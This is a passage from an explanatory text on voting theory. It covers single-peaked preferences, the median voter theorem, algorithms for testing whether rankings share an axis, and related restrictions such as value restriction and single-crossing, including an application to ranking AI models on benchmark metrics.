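To prove this, call the median peak c and compare it with any alternative a to its left. The median voter and everyone further along the line have peaks at c or to its right. For each of these voters, c either is their peak or lies between their peak and a, so they prefer c to a. There are (n + 1)/2 of them, which is more than half. If a is to the right of c, the same argument applies to the median voter and everyone before them.

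On the council, persons 3, 4 and 5 form a majority for 30 against any lower rate, and persons 1, 2 and 3 form a majority for it against any higher one. Vlek (2009) notes in *Duncan Black* that the shapes of people's preference curves don't affect the outcome. The curves may be steep on one side and nearly flat on the other, provided that each has a single peak.

### From a winner to a full ranking

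Arrow's conditions require a ranking of all the alternatives, not just a winner. We can build this ranking by applying the median voter theorem repeatedly.

If we delete 30 from everyone's ranking, the rankings are still single-peaked, since deleting an alternative cannot create a valley. The favourites are now 10, 20, 20, 40 and 50, so the median is 20, which beats all the remaining rates. If we also delete 20, the favourites are 10, 10, 40, 40 and 50, so 40 wins. Once 40 is deleted too, three people prefer 10 and two prefer 50, so 10 wins. The winners, in order, are 30, 20, 40, 10 and 50. Each beats every rate that comes after it, so the majority relation is transitive. The same procedure works for any single-peaked profile with an odd number of people.

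A second proof shows directly why there cannot be a cycle. Suppose three alternatives formed one, and let m be the one in the middle of the axis. In a cycle, each alternative loses to one of the others, so some alternative x beats m, and the remaining alternative y beats x. More than half the people prefer x to m, and more than half prefer y to x. Two groups that each contain more than half the people must share at least one member. That person ranks y first, x second and m last, which is a valley. Single-peaked preferences rule out valleys, so there is no cycle of three. With an odd number of people and no ties in their rankings, every vote between two alternatives has a winner, so if a beats b and b beats c, then a also beats c.

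This proof uses only one consequence of the axis, that every set of three alternatives includes one that nobody ranks last. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (2026) uses the name "Arrow's single-peaked domains" for sets of rankings with this property, and keeps Black's name for those with a single axis. Majority voting is transitive on both kinds, but picking the median peak requires an axis.

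The group's ranking is also single-peaked on the same axis. Suppose alternative b lies between the median peak and alternative a. Everyone whose peak is at the median or on the opposite side of it from a prefers b to a, and these voters are a majority. So when two alternatives are on the same side of the median peak, the group prefers the one nearer to it.

### Arrow's other conditions

With an odd number of three or more people and a fixed axis, majority voting meets every condition except unrestricted domain.

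- **Complete and transitive group ranking.** Every two-way vote has a winner, and the results are transitive.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone prefers x to y, x wins the vote unanimously.
- **IIA.** The vote between x and y counts only how people order x and y.
- **Non-dictatorship.** Anyone can be on the losing side. If person 3 submitted 10-20-30-40-50 and the other four submitted the reverse, all five rankings would be single-peaked and person 3 would lose every vote by four to one. The same could happen to any other member.

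So although the group's ranking in the council's original profile is identical to person 3's, person 3 is not a dictator.

When preferences are single-peaked, the theorem's proof fails at the step that shrinks a decisive coalition. On the council, any three people are decisive for every pair of rates. Shrinking such a coalition requires the Condorcet profile, in which one part of the coalition submits xyz, the other part yzx and everyone outside it zxy. No axis makes all three rankings single-peaked. If x, y and z are 10, 20 and 30, for example, the outsiders rank them 30-10-20, with a valley at 20. This profile therefore never arises, and no coalition of fewer than three people becomes decisive.

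### Even numbers and ties

If person 3 is absent, only two of the ten votes have a winner: 20 beats 10, and 40 beats 50, both by three votes to one. The other eight are tied two to two. Since 30 ties with both 10 and 20, a transitive ranking would have to tie 10 with 20, but 20 beats 10. The majority relation is therefore not transitive, which violates one of Arrow's conditions.

The damage is limited because, as Elkind and colleagues show, wins remain consistent for any number of people: if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z. Some alternatives are therefore always unbeaten, and these are the two middle peaks and everything between them. Here the middle peaks are 20 and 40, so 20, 30 and 40 are unbeaten, even though 30 is nobody's favourite. This may be enough for a group that only has to choose one alternative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political economist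 Charles Plott showed in 1973 that consistent wins are enough to keep a group's choice from depending on the path it takes to reach it.

A group that needs a full ranking has to break the ties, but it should not toss a separate coin for each one, because the results can form a cycle. If the tosses put 10 above 30 and 30 above 20, then 10 would have to rank above 20, but 20 beat 10 in the vote.

An even number of voters can tie, and the usual solution is to let the chair break ties, as Black did. The resulting ranking is transitive if the chair breaks every tie according to one ranking that is single-peaked on the same axis. This is equivalent to adding one more ballot, which makes the number of ballots odd. If the chair uses their own ranking, they effectively have two votes. In a group of four, the other three can still outvote them, but in a group of two the chair becomes a dictator.

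The group can avoid this by agreeing in advance to count an extra ballot that belongs to no member. For example, breaking ties in favour of the lower tax rate is equivalent to adding the ballot 10-20-30-40-50. With person 3 absent, this rule gives the group ranking 20-10-30-40-50. The rule favours low taxes, but Arrow's conditions don't require equal treatment of the alternatives, so it satisfies all of them except unrestricted domain, even in a group of two.

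Ties within people's own rankings can do more harm. Barberà and colleagues report that it is safe to allow ties for first place, or a tie between two alternatives on opposite sides of the peak, but that other ties can destroy the good results. Suppose that nine people are choosing between a low, a middle and a high rate:

- Four people like the low rate best and are indifferent between the other two.
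- Three people rank the middle rate first, the high rate second and the low rate last.
- Two people like the high rate best and are indifferent between the other two.

Nobody ranks the middle rate strictly below both of the others. Yet low beats middle by four votes to three, middle beats high by three to two, and high beats low by five to four, so the votes form a cycle even though the number of people is odd. The proof above relied on a person who belonged to both majorities and therefore had to have a valley. With indifference, a rate can win with support from less than half the group, so two winning sides need not share a member. Anyone who lets people submit ties therefore needs to check where in the rankings they occur.

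### What the group's ranking does not reflect

The group's ranking need not match any member's. Suppose person 2 changes their ranking to 20-30-40-50-10. The peaks are unchanged, so 30 still wins. But 50 now beats 10, and the group's ranking becomes 30-20-40-50-10, which nobody submitted. Person 3 is in the minority on that vote but is still on the winning side in the other nine. As the winning alternatives are removed one by one, different people can become the median voter. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, only three people vote, submitting abcd, bcda and cbad, and the group's ranking is bcad.

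This also shows that the peaks determine the winner but not the rest of the ranking. A council setting a tax rate only needs to ask its members for their favourite rates, but a panel that also has to choose a first and second reserve needs its members' full rankings.

Majority voting also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose the council may choose any percentage. With peaks at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, both the median and the mean are 30. If persons 4 and 5 wanted 90 and 95 instead, the mean would rise to 49 and the median would stay at 30.

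Which of the two is the better compromise depends on how dissatisfaction grows with distance. The table shows the five people's total dissatisfaction with each when their peaks are 10, 20, 30, 90 and 95.

| Rate chosen | Sum of distances from the peaks | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (median) | 155 | 8,325 |
| 49 (mean) | 174 | 6,520 |

If a person's dissatisfaction is proportional to the distance between the outcome and their peak, choosing the median peak gives the lowest total dissatisfaction. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of that distance, choosing the mean gives the lowest total. Both totals add one person's dissatisfaction to another's, which Arrow considered meaningless. Unlike the median, the mean also gives people a reason to exaggerate.

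### Why this restriction in particular

Single-peakedness is not the only restriction under which majority voting is transitive, and it isn't always the least demanding. With four, five and six alternatives, it permits 8, 16 and 32 rankings, whereas the largest sets that guarantee a transitive result contain 9, 20 and 45. Puppe (2016), in *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited*, explains what is special about it. Suppose that a set of permitted rankings makes majority voting transitive for any odd number of people, and also has three properties:

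- Every alternative comes first in at least one ranking.
- Any ranking can be turned into any other by swapping adjacent alternatives one pair at a time, without leaving the set.
- The set contains two rankings that are exact opposites.

Puppe proves that every ranking in such a set must be single-peaked on one axis. The largest sets, with 9, 20 and 45 rankings, can satisfy the last two properties, but only if at least one alternative can never be anyone's favourite, which would be an odd assumption for a council choosing a tax rate.

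Puppe calls the result a conditional defence of single-peakedness. Anyone who accepts the three properties and wants majority voting to be transitive in every case has to assume single-peakedness, but the result doesn't show that people have such preferences. If single-peakedness is doubtful in a setting where the three properties hold, so is the guarantee that majority voting will be transitive.

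Bhattacharya and Pramanik (2026), in *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains*, arrive at the same set of preferences by studying two rules, one that chooses the lowest peak anyone reports and one that chooses the highest. They prove that, if every alternative can be somebody's favourite, both rules prevent anyone from gaining by misreporting exactly when all the permitted rankings are single-peaked on the axis.

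The lowest-peak rule shows why. If the result is below the peak of someone with a single-peaked ranking, they can only pull it further down, which is worse for them. Otherwise they already have their favourite. Now suppose that someone's ranking begins 30-10-20, with a valley at 20, and everyone else reports a peak of 20. An honest report gives 20, but by claiming that 10 is their favourite, this person gets 10, which they prefer. A ranking that begins 10-30-20 creates the same opportunity under the highest-peak rule.

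### What people have to agree on

The people in a single-peaked profile need not agree on what is best. Majority voting works here even though persons 1 and 5 disagree about all ten pairs of rates. Their rankings are both single-peaked on the same axis, the scale of tax rates. Because the two rankings are exact opposites, no other axis makes both single-peaked, except the same scale reversed.

Single-peakedness rules out majority cycles only if everyone's ranking is single-peaked on the same axis. Any ranking is single-peaked on some axis, such as one that lists the alternatives in the order of that ranking. Even the three rankings that produced the grant panel's cycle are each single-peaked on an axis of their own.

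Black expected people to share an axis when they vote on a quantity. Vlek gives the example of the school-leaving age, and quotes Black's view that single-peaked curves would arise "in some important practical problems". Black thought that people facing such a choice first settle on the value they want, then like other values less the further those values are from it. Elkind and colleagues give the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20%. It would be surprising if this politician ranked 70% second and 40% third.

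Arrow had a more general reason for discussing single-peakedness. According to Barberà and colleagues, he did so in a chapter on similarity as the basis of social welfare judgements. He meant similarity in how people see the alternatives. Voters who all place the parties in the same order from left to right are alike in this sense, even if they support different parties. Arrow conjectured that any solution to the problem of combining people's preferences depends on some similarity in their attitudes.

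Barberà and colleagues add other situations where single-peaked preferences are plausible. People choosing where to put a library along a road may want it as near to their homes as possible. People dividing a fixed budget between schools and roads may also have such preferences if they think extra money does less good the more a service already has. Each person then has a favorite division and likes others less the further they are from it.

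A natural scale doesn't guarantee single-peaked preferences. In Arrow's example from Congress, the options can be ordered by how many schools would receive federal aid: none, public schools only, or both public and parochial schools. But a supporter of parochial schools might most want aid for both kinds, and prefer no aid to aid for only the competing public schools. This person ranks the middle option last, so the ranking isn't single-peaked. A different order would make it single-peaked, but might not work for the other voters' rankings. Elections raise a similar difficulty because candidates differ in more than their position between left and right, and voters may disagree about that position.

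## Testing whether a set of rankings is single-peaked

Often nobody knows the axis in advance. A hiring committee has no obvious line along which to place its candidates, and voters may disagree about where a politician stands. We can still check from the ballots whether any axis makes them all single-peaked. Trying every axis soon becomes impractical, since ten alternatives have 1,814,400 possible axes, counting an axis and its reverse as one, but much faster methods exist.

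### Who comes last

Only the two ends of an axis can come last in a single-peaked ranking. So if three different alternatives each come last on somebody's ballot, as in the grant panel's cycle, no axis makes all the ballots single-peaked. The same check works on any three alternatives after the rest are deleted from the ballots.

Rankings can pass the check without being single-peaked. Suppose one person ranks four tax rates 10-20-30-40 and another ranks them 40-20-30-10. In any set of three rates, two people can put at most two last, so their rankings pass. But the full test shows that no axis fits both rankings.

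### Building the axis from the outside in

The full test places the last-ranked alternatives at the ends, removes them from the ballots and repeats the process on what is left. Elkind and colleagues give a version that combines two earlier algorithms, from 1994 and 2008:

1. Among the alternatives not yet placed, list those that somebody ranks last. If there are three or more, stop, because no axis exists.
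2. If there are two, put them at opposite ends of the unfilled gap. If there is one, put it at either end.
3. Once there is an alternative on each side of the gap, some placements are forced. Call the alternatives bordering the gap l (on the left) and r (on the right). Suppose somebody ranks l above x and x above r, and also prefers another unplaced alternative to x. Then x must go next to r. If they rank r above x and x above l instead, x must go next to l. If the ballots force x to both sides, or two alternatives to the same side, no axis exists.
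4. Remove the placed alternatives from the ballots and repeat. When only one is left, it fills the gap.

The third step prevents valleys. In the first case, placing x next to l would put it between l and the other unplaced alternative, both of which this person prefers to x.

Here is the test on the five council members' rankings, which were 10-20-30-40-50, 20-10-30-40-50, 30-20-40-10-50, 40-50-30-20-10 and 50-40-30-20-10.

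| Round | Last among the unplaced | Forced placements | Axis so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 (persons 1, 2, 3) and 10 (persons 4, 5) | None | 10 … 50 |
| 2 | 40 (persons 1, 2, 3) and 20 (persons 4, 5) | Persons 1 and 2 rank 10 above 40 above 50, so 40 goes next to 50. Persons 4 and 5 rank 50 above 20 above 10, so 20 goes next to 10. | 10, 20 … 40, 50 |
| 3 | Only 30 is left | None | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 |

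The result is the scale of tax rates, although the test uses the numbers only as names. With the two rankings 10-20-30-40 and 40-20-30-10, the test puts 10 and 40 at the ends. Both people rank 30 below 20. The first person ranks 10 above 30 and 30 above 40, so 30 must be next to 40. The second ranks 40 above 30 and 30 above 10, so 30 must be next to 10. It can't be next to both, because 20 also lies between the ends, so no axis fits both rankings.

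The running time is proportional to the number of people times the number of alternatives, about as long as it takes to read the ballots. An older, slower method, which John Bartholdi and Michael Trick published in 1986, uses a table of 0s and 1s. Each alternative has a column. Each person has one row for their top choice, one for their top two, one for their top three and so on, with a 1 in the column of each alternative included. The profile is single-peaked exactly when some order of the columns puts the 1s in every row side by side. This is the earlier condition that a person's top choices always form an unbroken stretch of the axis.

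The test may find one of several possible axes. If everyone ranks the same few alternatives above all the others, those alternatives form a block on the axis, and reversing the block gives another valid axis. Elkind and colleagues give an example in which three people's rankings of nine alternatives fit 16 axes. A committee should therefore be cautious about interpreting the axis it finds as, for example, experience or political leaning. The choice of axis doesn't affect the majority relation, which depends only on the rankings.

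### Two patterns that rule out an axis

In 2011 the economists Miguel Ballester and Guillaume Haeringer proved that a profile is single-peaked exactly when it contains neither of these patterns:

- **Three people and three alternatives.** Each person ranks a different one of the three below the other two.
- **Two people and four alternatives, a, b, c and d.** One person ranks a and d above b, and b above c. The other ranks c and d above b, and b above a.

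The two rankings of four tax rates show the second pattern, with 10 as a, 30 as b, 40 as c and 20 as d.

This theorem means that two or three people's rankings of three or four alternatives are always enough to prove that a profile is not single-peaked, however many ballots there are. It also means that adding people or alternatives can never make such a profile single-peaked.

### Measuring a near miss

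A single careless ballot can stop a profile of thousands from being single-peaked, so it is useful to know how far a profile is from having that property. Suppose person 3 on the council protests by submitting 10-50-20-40-30. Persons 1 and 5 still have opposite rankings, so the tax scale and its reverse are the only possible axes, and the new ranking has a valley on both. The table gives the smallest repair of each kind and how hard it is to find one in general.

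| Repair | Smallest repair in the example | If the axis is unknown | If the axis is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove people | 1 (person 3) | NP-complete | Easy |
| Remove alternatives from every ballot | 2 (for example, 30 and 50) | Easy | Easy |
| Swap neighbouring alternatives on ballots | 4 | NP-complete | Easy |

"Easy" means that some algorithm solves the problem in time that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the profile. Nobody knows such an algorithm for any NP-complete problem. This matters little for a small committee, because a computer can try every subset of its members, and five people form only 32 subsets. For larger groups, Elkind and colleagues report a fast method that never removes more than twice the smallest possible number of people. If the axis is fixed, the smallest number is the number of people whose rankings have a valley.

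The best measure depends on what probably went wrong. If a few voters misunderstood the question, counting people makes sense. If some voters reject one option, such as the current tax rate, on principle, counting alternatives makes more sense, although removing an alternative discards everybody's opinion of it. Counting swaps distinguishes a small slip from a protest like person 3's.

Rankings can fail to be single-peaked for other reasons, which call for different repairs. Residents choosing a library might care most about its site and then rank several designs for each site. If everyone ranks the designs for each site consecutively, merging those designs into one alternative may make the rankings single-peaked, and the best way to merge is easy to compute. The residents may also fall into two camps, each single-peaked on its own axis. Testing whether such a division exists is easy for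 two camps but NP-complete for three or more.

A set of rankings that is almost single-peaked can still produce a majority cycle. The rankings abc, bca and cab do so, yet they become single-peaked if any one person is removed or if cab is changed to cba. A group with a nearly single-peaked profile still has to check whether the few rankings that don't fit could change the result of a close vote.

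### Incomplete rankings

People often rank only some of the alternatives. In *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates*, Fitzsimmons and Lackner (2019) ask whether the gaps in a set of incomplete rankings can be filled so that all the rankings are single-peaked on the same axis. How hard this is to determine depends on the form of the gaps.

If people submit an arbitrary collection of comparisons, such as "a over b" and "c over d", the problem is NP-complete, even when one person has given a full ranking. The problem is easy if people sort the alternatives into tiers, or list their first few choices and leave the rest unranked. Bartholdi and Trick's table still works in these cases, where each row represents a tier and everything above it. If the axis is known, the problem is easy for any kind of incomplete ballot.

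However, Fitzsimmons and Lackner point out that majority voting on the incomplete ballots may not be transitive even if the gaps can be filled in this way. Elkind and colleagues give an example with five people, in which one submits bac, two submit cba, and two put a first and leave b and c unranked. Then b beats a by three votes to two, a beats c by three to two, and c beats b by two to one.

Filling the gaps removes this cycle. Somebody ranks c last and somebody ranks a last, so b must be in the middle of the axis. If the two people who named only a have single-peaked full rankings, they must prefer b to c. With their votes, b beats c by three to two, and the group's ranking is bac. But their ballots cannot confirm that their full rankings are single-peaked.

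A group that already knows the axis can collect full rankings with few questions. It asks each person which end of the axis they like less, ranks that alternative below the rest, and repeats the question with the shortened axis. Ten alternatives need nine questions, whereas finding an unrestricted ranking by comparing pairs can take 22 or more. The answers always produce a ranking that is single-peaked on the axis, so this method cannot detect a person whose preferences are not.

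### What chance alone produces

Small profiles often pass the test by chance. With three alternatives, a profile is single-peaked exactly when at least one of them never comes last. For n people, there are 3 × 4ⁿ ways to choose one alternative and fill in the ballots so that it never comes last. This counts a profile twice if everyone puts the same alternative last, and there are 3 × 2ⁿ such profiles. For three people, 192 − 24 = 168 of the 216 possible profiles are therefore single-peaked.

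If three people rank three alternatives at random, 7 in 9 profiles are single-peaked and only 1 in 18 has a cycle, so a panel of this size learns very little from passing the test.

*On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (Lackner and Lackner, 2015) calculates the chance that some axis fits a profile when every ranking is equally likely and people's rankings are independent. That chance falls quickly as the profile grows.

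| People | 3 alternatives | 4 alternatives | 5 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 83% | 58% |
| 5 | 38% | 5% | Under 0.26% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.02% | Under 0.0001% |

The council has five people and five alternatives, so luck is a very unlikely explanation for its result.

Strong agreement can also make a profile single-peaked, so ruling out luck does not establish that people have an axis in mind. If everyone submits the same ranking, the profile is single-peaked. Lackner and Lackner also considered rankings that are lightly scrambled copies of one original. When the scrambling is light enough, 50 people's rankings of five alternatives fit some axis at least 49% of the time. It is therefore worth checking how much the rankings differ before concluding that people have an axis in mind.

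### AI models ranked by several metrics

The rankings in a profile can also come from measurements rather than people. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. A benchmark often records several metrics, such as accuracy and speed, and each metric gives a ranking of the models. Combining these rankings into one leaderboard is Arrow's problem, with metrics as the voters and models as the alternatives.

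Their main data came from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, as run by the evaluation framework HELM. They used six metrics and 22 language models from 2023 and 2024, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 2. Four of the metrics measure accuracy and differ only in how closely an answer must match the correct one. The other two measure efficiency, by running time and output length.

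Gordienko and colleagues formed 83 sets of three to nine models, 23 by hand and 60 at random. They paired each set with all 42 ways of choosing three or more of the six metrics, which gave 3,486 combinations. Each combination had one profile per subject, for a total of 198,702 profiles. They broke ties alphabetically and tested each profile by trying every possible axis.

On the subject Human Aging, for example, accuracy, time and length each favoured a different model.

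| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 Preview | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Preview |
| Length | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Preview |

No metric ranks GPT-4 last, so the profile is single-peaked with GPT-4 in the middle. GPT-4 beats each of the others by two metrics to one. On Formal Logic, the same three metrics produced a cycle among GPT-4 Preview, GPT-3.5 and a version of the Chinese model Qwen.

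With ties broken alphabetically, the profiles were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations, or 40.9%. When Gordienko and colleagues instead broke ties at random, separately for each subject, the share of combinations fell to 30.3% on average. The share of individual profiles that were single-peaked barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

The choice of metrics matters far more. The next table covers profiles with exactly three metrics.

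| Metrics | Single-peaked | Transitive majority relation |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The first row provides little evidence about whether different goals can be reconciled, because the accuracy metrics are nearly copies of one another. In the second row, two similar voters can outvote the third on almost every pair, much as Zelig and his neighbour always win on their committee of three, so the majority ranking is largely a ranking by accuracy. Only the last row tests a real conflict between goals, and one in five of its profiles has no consistent majority ranking.

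The majority relation was transitive in 93.65% of all the profiles, compared with 66.64% for random rankings with the same numbers of models and metrics. The gap is small for the smallest profiles and widens as the number of models grows. The figures for three metrics were as follows.

| Models | Single-peaked, HELM | Single-peaked, random | Transitive, HELM | Transitive, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
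| 3 | 92.6% | 77.8% | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| 5 | 58.8% | 11.0% | 94.0% | 67.6% |
| 9 | 22.6% | 0.004% | 80.0% | 14.2% |

### After a failed test

As with the grant panel, a profile can fail the test and still have a consistent majority ranking, and many did on HELM. With nine models and three metrics, more than three-quarters of the profiles were not single-peaked, but only a fifth had an inconsistent majority ranking.

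Gordienko and colleagues found a more extreme case in OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets. They compared seven classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) on 80 datasets by accuracy, training time and prediction time. None of the 80 profiles was single-peaked, and four met another sufficient condition, group separability (discussed in the next section). Yet 40 had a consistent majority ranking, and 61 had a Condorcet winner. The 50% rate of consistent majority rankings is not necessarily better than chance, since the random rate for seven alternatives must lie between 67.6%, the rate for five, and 14.2%, the rate for nine.

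The study also compared six classifiers on PMLB, another collection of datasets, by accuracy and two measures of robustness. Only 17 of the 63 datasets met any of the study's sufficient conditions, but 51 had a consistent majority ranking and 60 had a Condorcet winner.

Someone who has all the ballots can check for a cycle by counting the majority votes. Testing for an axis also gives some assurance about what would happen if the ballots were different. Suppose three people submit abc, one submits bca and one submits cab. The majority ranking is abc, but the profile is not single-peaked because each alternative comes last on some ballot. If two of the three abc voters don't vote, the remaining ballots form a cycle. Removing voters from a single-peaked profile leaves it single-peaked, so any odd number of the original voters would produce a consistent ranking. Repeating a ranking also preserves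 single-peakedness, so a benchmark designer can give a metric extra weight by counting its ranking several times.

If a profile meets none of the sufficient conditions, Gordienko and colleagues recommend these checks, in order:

1. Count the majority votes. If the majority relation is complete and transitive, report it as the ranking.
2. Otherwise, look for a Condorcet winner, which is enough if the aim is to choose one alternative.
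3. If there is none, find the smallest group of alternatives whose members all beat everything outside it. Use this group as a shortlist and choose from it by whatever matters most in the application, such as accuracy.

On OpenML, 19 datasets reached the third check, and for 18 of them the shortlist was shorter than the full list of classifiers.

They also advise testing whether the result holds under small changes in the data. For profiles on HELM with a consistent ranking by accuracy, time and length, they repeatedly resampled the exam questions and recalculated all three metrics. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%.

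Each subject has its own majority ranking, so a leaderboard for the whole benchmark requires combining the 57 rankings into one. Gordienko and colleagues choose a ranking that is central among them, roughly as a median is central among numbers. The subjects are the voters in this step, and even if an axis is found within each subject, there may not be one axis that fits all 57 rankings.

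## Other restrictions that allow a consistent rule

A shared axis prevents cycles because, among any three alternatives, nobody ranks the middle one last. Other patterns in people's rankings also prevent cycles, and some don't require an axis. In 1966 Amartya Sen found a condition that covers most of these patterns.

### Value restriction

A profile is *value-restricted* if every set of three alternatives includes one that no voter ranks first among the three, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks third. The alternative and the position may differ from one set of three to the next. For example, every member of a hiring committee might rank Ann first or second in one set of three candidates, and Bill first or third in another.

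Three alternatives have six rankings, which divide into two Condorcet profiles.

| One Condorcet profile | The other |
|---|---|
| abc | acb |
| bca | cba |
| cab | bac |

A profile meets Sen's condition, value restriction, exactly when no three people's rankings of any three alternatives form a Condorcet profile, so that at least one ranking is missing from each column. If a never comes first, for example, then abc and acb are both missing, one from each column. Every other restriction also removes one ranking from each column, because each column has each alternative once in each position. Conversely, any two rankings from different columns agree in exactly one position, as abc and cba do on b in second place. So if at least one ranking is missing from each column, some alternative never occupies some position.

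Value restriction therefore makes majority voting transitive for an odd number of people. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Any two majorities share at least one person, so somebody ranks a above b and b above c, which makes their ranking abc. By the same argument, somebody ranks them bca and somebody else cab. These three rankings form a Condorcet profile, which value restriction excludes. With an even number of people there may be ties, but wins are still transitive, as they are with single-peaked preferences.

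In 1969 Sen and the economist Prasanta Pattanaik showed that no looser condition guarantees a consistent result if each person may hold any permitted ranking, regardless of what others hold. Elkind and colleagues give a short proof for odd numbers of people. Suppose the permitted rankings include abc, bca and cab. In a group of five, two people might hold abc, two bca and one cab. Then a beats b by three votes to two, b beats c by four to one, and c beats a by three to two, so the majority results form a cycle. The same construction works for any larger odd number.

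This result applies to lists of permitted rankings drawn up before anyone votes. As with single-peakedness, a particular set of ballots can violate the condition and still give a consistent majority ranking.

Single-peakedness is a "never worst" restriction. A "never best" restriction holds when people living along a road each want a polluting factory as far from their own home as possible, because the middle one of any three sites is then nobody's favourite.

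Even when every set of three alternatives has one that no voter ranks worst, the rankings may not share an axis, as 10-20-30-40 and 40-20-30-10 showed. In *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality*, Markström, Riis and Zhou (2024) counted the lists of rankings that meet this condition. For nine alternatives, there are 1,066,496 essentially different lists to which no ranking can be added without breaking the condition. All have the same number of rankings, but only one comes from an axis.

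### Lining up the people

A profile is *single-crossing* if the people, rather than the alternatives, can be lined up so that, for each pair of alternatives, the preference between them switches at most once along the line. Economists use this condition in models of income tax, where people are lined up by income.

Suppose a town of five households is choosing an income tax of 10, 20 or 30 per cent. Each household values the services the tax pays for at 2,000 a year at the lowest rate, 4,000 at the middle rate and 9,000 at the highest, which would also pay for a hospital. The table shows each household's income after tax plus the value of the services, in thousands.

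| Income | At 10% | At 20% | At 30% | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 12 | 16 | 30-20-10 |
| 30 | 29 | 28 | 30 | 30-10-20 |
| 40 | 38 | 36 | 37 | 10-30-20 |
| 60 | 56 | 52 | 51 | 10-20-30 |
| 80 | 74 | 68 | 65 | 10-20-30 |

A rise in the tax rate costs a richer household more, but brings every household the same services. If one household gains from the rise, every poorer household gains too, so the profile is single-crossing. It is not single-peaked, because each of the three rates is some household's last choice. Majority voting still gives a consistent ranking. The 10% rate beats 20% by four votes to one and 30% by three to two, and 30% beats 20% by three to two. The group's ranking is therefore 10-30-20, the same as that of the middle-income household.

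When the number of people is odd, the group's ranking is always that of the person in the middle of the line. Suppose this person prefers x to y. Opinion on x and y switches at most once along the line, so it cannot switch on both sides of the middle person. Everybody on at least one side therefore agrees with the middle person, and together they are a majority. The same argument applies to every pair. With single-peaked preferences, by contrast, the group's ranking may be one that nobody submitted.

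If the same household is always in the middle, its ranking becomes the group's in every profile the rule has to handle. That makes it a dictator by Arrow's definition, as Zelig was, although its vote counts no more than anybody else's. This can't happen if the domain is a list of rankings, such as the four in the table, and each household may hold any of them, because any household can then end up in the minority.

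Nobody in the town likes 20% best. Puppe points out that if every alternative were somebody's favourite, the profile would also be single-peaked, with the first person's ranking as the axis. Suppose the first person ranks x above y above z, and someone further along the line ranks y below both x and z. A person whose favourite is y agrees with the first person that y is better than z, so they stand before the later one. But they prefer y to x, while the first person and the later one both prefer x to y, so opinion on that pair switches twice.

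Not every single-peaked profile is single-crossing. The rankings abcd, abdc, bacd and badc are all single-peaked on the axis c, b, a, d. If four people hold one each, a single-crossing order would have to put the two who prefer a to b in one half of the line, and the two who prefer c to d in either the same half or the other half. This is impossible because the two pairs share exactly one person.

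### Sorting the alternatives into groups

The economist Ken-ichi Inada described another restriction in the 1960s. A profile is *group-separable* if every set of two or more alternatives splits into two groups such that each person ranks all of one group above all of the other. People may disagree about which group is better.

Elkind and colleagues illustrate this with people who rank six cities by comparing the continents first, and then regions and countries within each continent. Three of these rankings follow.

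| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | Austin, Calgary, Bergen, Nice, Madrid, Lisbon |
| 2 | Nice, Madrid, Lisbon, Bergen, Austin, Calgary |
| 3 | Calgary, Austin, Nice, Madrid, Lisbon, Bergen |

Each voter ranks all the cities on one continent above all those on the other, so a single vote between North America and Europe settles every comparison between an American city and a European one. North America wins by two votes to one. Austin then beats Calgary and southern Europe beats Bergen, also by two to one, and everyone ranks Nice above Madrid and Madrid above Lisbon. These five votes settle all fifteen pairs and give the ranking Austin, Calgary, Nice, Madrid, Lisbon, Bergen. No cycle can arise, because each vote puts one whole block of cities above another. The ballots are not single-peaked on any axis, since Lisbon, Calgary and Bergen each come last on one of them.

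Group separability implies a "never middle" restriction: any three alternatives can be split into one and two so that everyone ranks the single alternative either above or below both of the others. But satisfying "never middle" doesn't make a profile group-separable. The rankings abcd and cadb satisfy it for every set of three, yet the four alternatives can't be split into two groups so that each person ranks all of one group above all of the other.

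Everyone has to use the same hierarchy, and anyone who dislikes a group must rank even a very good city in it below the groups they prefer. Ranking Nice first, Calgary second and Bergen lower breaks the pattern.

### Trees and circles

In 1982, the economist Gabrielle Demange studied cases like choosing a site for a library along a road that branches. If the possible sites form a network without loops, a person's ranking is *single-peaked on a tree* when their preference falls along every path that leads away from their favourite site.

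With an odd number of people, such a network always has a Condorcet winner. It can be found by starting at any site and repeatedly moving to a neighbouring site that beats the current one. There are no loops, so the walk must end at a site c that beats all its neighbours. For any other site d, let x be the first site after c on the path from c to d. A majority prefers c to x. None of these people can prefer d to x, because x would then be a valley on the path. They therefore all prefer c to d, so c beats d.

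However, a full ranking may not exist. Suppose a central town x has separate roads to three villages, a, b and c, and three people submit the rankings xabc, xbca and xcab. Everyone ranks the town first, but majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. A council that needs one site can build in the town. If it also needs a reserve site, or if the land in the town becomes unavailable, it must choose among the villages, where the rankings form the Condorcet profile. On an axis, deleting an alternative never leaves the others in a cycle. Demange showed that a tree guarantees a transitive majority relation only if it is a single path.

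Trees can also describe politics. Elkind and colleagues suggest a left-to-right scale that branches at the ends, since it can be hard to say whether an environmental party is further left than a women's rights party. Voters can then rank the parties at the extremes differently, and a Condorcet winner still exists.

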